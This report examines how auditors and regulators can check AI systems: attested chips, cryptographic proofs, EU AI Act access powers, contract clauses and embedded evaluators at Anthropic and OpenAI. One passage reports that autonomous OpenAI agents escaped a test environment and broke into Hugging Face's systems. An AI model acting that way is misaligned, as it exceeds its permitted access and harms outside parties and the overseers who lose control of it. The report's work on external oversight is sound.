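A special chip can avoid most of the computation that a mathematical proof requires. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a fingerprint of a program when it starts and signs the fingerprint with the key, and an auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public information. The program can load the committed model, run the auditor's cases through it and release only the fairness gap. Because the chip runs the model normally, without proving each step, this method can handle much larger models than mathematical proofs can.

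The same arrangement can protect training records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a computing cluster that both sides trust. The verifier holds only fingerprints of the training data and the snapshots, and the cluster checks the originals. The developer has to verify that the cluster can't communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage.

Attestation shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer and to whoever has physical access to the chip, who may well be the supplier. Someone who extracted the chip's signing key could sign a false record that an auditor could not distinguish from a genuine one. Security researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors. An oversight body can reduce the risk by keeping the machines on neutral premises and refusing signatures from chip models with known faults. If chips were compromised, the body would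 have to repeat the audits that relied on them.

Mathematical proofs also rely on assumptions, though not on secrets held in a chip. Liang and colleagues' method relies on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. One version of ZKAudit also needs shared starting numbers that somebody has generated securely. More than 75 parties had contributed to those numbers by 2024, and the numbers are secure if at least one of those parties was honest.

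*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, where people may want to recheck the evidence later without trusting any hardware. It recommends proofs of a sample for a continuous stream of many decisions, and trusted hardware only where the parties are willing to trust it.

An agency could also combine attested hardware with proofs. Suppose it runs a 13-billion-parameter language model on attested hardware and publishes commitments to the model and to every decision. The auditor then picks 300 decisions at random and asks the supplier for full proofs. If broken hardware had concealed false results in 1% of decisions, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one, for which the supplier could not produce a valid proof. With texts of 512 tokens, the 300 proofs would take about 11 hours.

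## Powers to see more: law, contracts and resident evaluators

A supplier can refuse to produce a cryptographic proof, and no proof can replace the licences, emails and minutes that settle questions of permission and intent. An oversight body that needs more than the agency or supplier offers has to rely on a legal power or a contract. Two AI companies have also voluntarily agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

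### What EU authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act gives access rights to three kinds of public body. One is market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check whether products on sale follow the rules. Under Article 74, they can demand the documentation and the training, validation and test data from the supplier of a high-risk AI system, as far as their work requires. High-risk systems include scores that help decide whether people receive or keep public benefits.

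Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons for its request and meet two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data quality and record-keeping. The authority must also have exhausted the tests and checks it could do with the supplier's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

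An authority could have met the second condition for OxRec by entering the three invented people from the earlier example, because the results would have contradicted the published formula. If the formula had been secret, the authority would have had to argue that its checks were insufficient even though they had revealed nothing wrong. The wording allows that argument, but a supplier could contest it.

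Code may also be the wrong thing to ask for, since what a model has learned is in its parameters, which the source-code provision does not mention. Annex VII of the Act, on certification before sale, lets the certifying body request the trained model, including its parameters, under similar conditions. A market surveillance authority should ask for the parameters explicitly, relying if necessary on its general power under EU product law to demand technical information.

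Article 77, as adopted in 2024, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request any documentation created or kept under the Act if they need it for their mandate. If the documents don't show whether anyone broke the law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. Such a test would have helped the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in the childcare benefit case.

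Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models when a provider has not supplied enough information to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request query access, further technical access and source code, and can appoint independent experts. Each request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines for refusing.

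The AI Office has been able to use these powers since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as benefits and policing, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Because the source-code power depends on requirements that do not yet apply, an authority would struggle to use it on a benefits score before December 2027. National powers can fill some of the gap, as when the Dutch Inspectorate read the OxRec code in 2025.

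Researchers, journalists and civil society groups get no such rights from the AI Act. Hartmann and colleagues contrast it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and gives approved researchers access to data. They want similar access to at least the high-risk AI systems. The history of Dutch public scores supports them, since even authorities with strong powers have to know where to look, and journalists raised the alarm about DUO before any regulator had measured the gap.

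### Rights written into a contract

An agency can also write audit rights into the contract when it buys a system, as GAO advises US federal agencies to do. Unlike Article 74, a contract can grant access to code and parameters without requiring other checks to fail first. A contract for a benefits score could let the agency enter test cases into the installed version, keep a log of every score and inspect the parameters at the supplier's offices. It could also require the supplier to give notice before each update.

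The agency has to negotiate these rights before it signs, because the supplier has little reason to add them afterwards. A contract normally gives rights only to its parties, so a clause that lets "the agency" inspect the model may not let a state comptroller or a court's expert do so. The clause should name them too. The contract also does not bind a company the supplier relies on, such as the developer of the base model behind a specialised chatbot, unless the supplier has obtained the same rights from that company.

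The federal government can offer suppliers enough business to insist on access. A municipality like Nissewaard has less bargaining power and would benefit more from a statute that applies regardless of what it negotiated. But a contract can take effect sooner. An agency that signed one in December 2026 could inspect a model's code almost a year before the EU's high-risk requirements apply.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

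An agency may run its chatbot on a model from a company over which it has little influence, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies have begun to give selected outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies models' internals.

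In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, which three researchers carried out over six days at OpenAI's offices.

| Evaluators | Access | What the company can have removed |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and conversations with staff | Information in narrow categories set in advance |
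| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training snapshots, relevant training data, monitoring systems and some staff | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Investigators of the Hugging Face breach | Work on seven agreed questions, with no queries to the main model involved | Any non-public information |

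The six METR staff at Anthropic have company laptops and desks. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. But Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

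OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) argue that the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team can be approached by employees OpenAI has not approved in advance, but must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them.

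This matters because staff often know about problems that nobody has written down, as FEMA's officials did with their damage model. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

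The other two assessments at OpenAI differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, but will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz reasonably compares Goodfire's role to contract work. OpenAI's assessments focus on safeguards and on alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, so a public agency could not cite them as evidence that its chatbot treats groups equally or that OpenAI had a right to its training data.

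Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the limits of the six-week pilot, including that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

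That restriction conflicts with a main reason for placing evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, the board's committee would learn of it, but the public would not.

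The Hugging Face investigators had even less to work with. Three people worked for six days, a total of 18 person-days, or about two and a half for each of the seven questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, or roughly 500 person-days. The investigators also could not test for themselves how the main model would behave in similar circumstances.

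The law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Goyal and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, requires reports only of narrowly defined critical incidents. These mainly involve death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

### A report whose evidence stayed secret

Three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could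 and could not discuss.

A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On 4 December, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that information kept out of a publication can still be shown to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December.

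Byrne's argument is stronger. White's reason was that competitors could use the material, which would justify withholding it from the public but not from a committee that kept it secret. Anthropic could reply that a parliament is more likely to leak than six evaluators are, but that argument is not in the letter.

Not everyone thinks confidential access is enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to discuss "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might escape human control. If experts don't yet agree on what good evidence looks like, other researchers need to see the evidence themselves rather than rely on a trusted evaluator's private judgement. In METR's assessment, for example, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

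The argument is weaker for a fairness gap. Once someone has chosen the rate and the groups to compare, an auditor can count selections confidentially and publish the counts without releasing personal files or the model's parameters. Readers still have to trust the auditor's count, but a second auditor with the same access could check it.

### Objections to wider access

Companies object that auditors could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that even query access can help outsiders copy a model, extract its training data or bypass its safeguards. This concern is serious for a large commercial model that cost a great deal to train, but it hardly applies to a small score that an agency built itself, because the agency has no competitors. The formula for a small score bought from a supplier may be a trade secret, but an auditor can inspect its few dozen numbers in a locked room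 without taking a copy.

An auditor should also start with the least sensitive access that can answer the question. Extra queries usually help an auditor measure a fairness gap more than access to the model's internals does, so Goyal and colleagues suggest that a supplier that can't share parameters could offer more queries instead.

An agency may also want secrecy for Nissewaard's reason, that people could use the details to cheat. That is a reason to keep a fraud score from the public, but not from an auditor who is bound to secrecy. The argument does not apply to OxRec, whose formula is already public.

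Personal data are a problem for both kinds of model. A language model may have memorised private text, so its parameters can expose people's information. A small score's parameters reveal very little about anyone, but the agency's development and outcome records may contain thousands of people's debts, illnesses and family circumstances. The auditor can work on those records on the agency's premises and take away only the counts.

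Giving more people access also gives attackers more ways to get in. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of paid credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was taken, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. For a large model whose parameters are valuable to criminals and foreign governments, this risk favours inspection on the company's own machines, but the company could then observe what the evaluators look for. An agency can reasonably give an auditor a copy of a small model, since its theft would do limited harm.

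Auditors may also lack the skills to use the access they are given. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes a safety audit by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The audit needed so much scientific and engineering help from Anthropic that it took staff away from the company's own evaluations. Anthropic also thought it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. That may well be right, but a supplier that knows the methods in advance can also prepare for them.

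The same post shows how easily a fairness test can mislead. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0 on a measure where 0 means no bias. One of the test's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions, and it turned out that they were not. An outside auditor who received only the score might have certified the models as fair without discovering that they were useless.

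Even a skilled auditor may need more than access to the model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that the software around an AI agent can change how well it performs, and that testing a complete agent is still expensive. A small score is much easier to check, because an auditor with some statistical training can recalculate its results, as the Dutch Inspectorate did for OxRec.

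The last objection is that evaluators who work inside a company may lose their independence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report could lose a great deal of future work.

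Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But OpenAI still supplies the computing power, approves the staff and decides on further access. An unpaid evaluator can therefore depend on a company's goodwill as much as a paid one, especially if it hopes to be given access again.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners. Both involve daily access, but bank examiners work for a regulator with a legal right to be there, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. In the United States, fees from national banks pay for the federal agency that supervises them, and the banks don't choose their examiners. A similar levy on AI companies could fund evaluators without letting any company select or dismiss them. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support resident evaluators,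 including their funding, access and independence.

A public audit office examining an agency's own small model does not have this problem, because the agency neither hires nor pays it. The office may still lack staff who can test a model, and public money could pay for them too.
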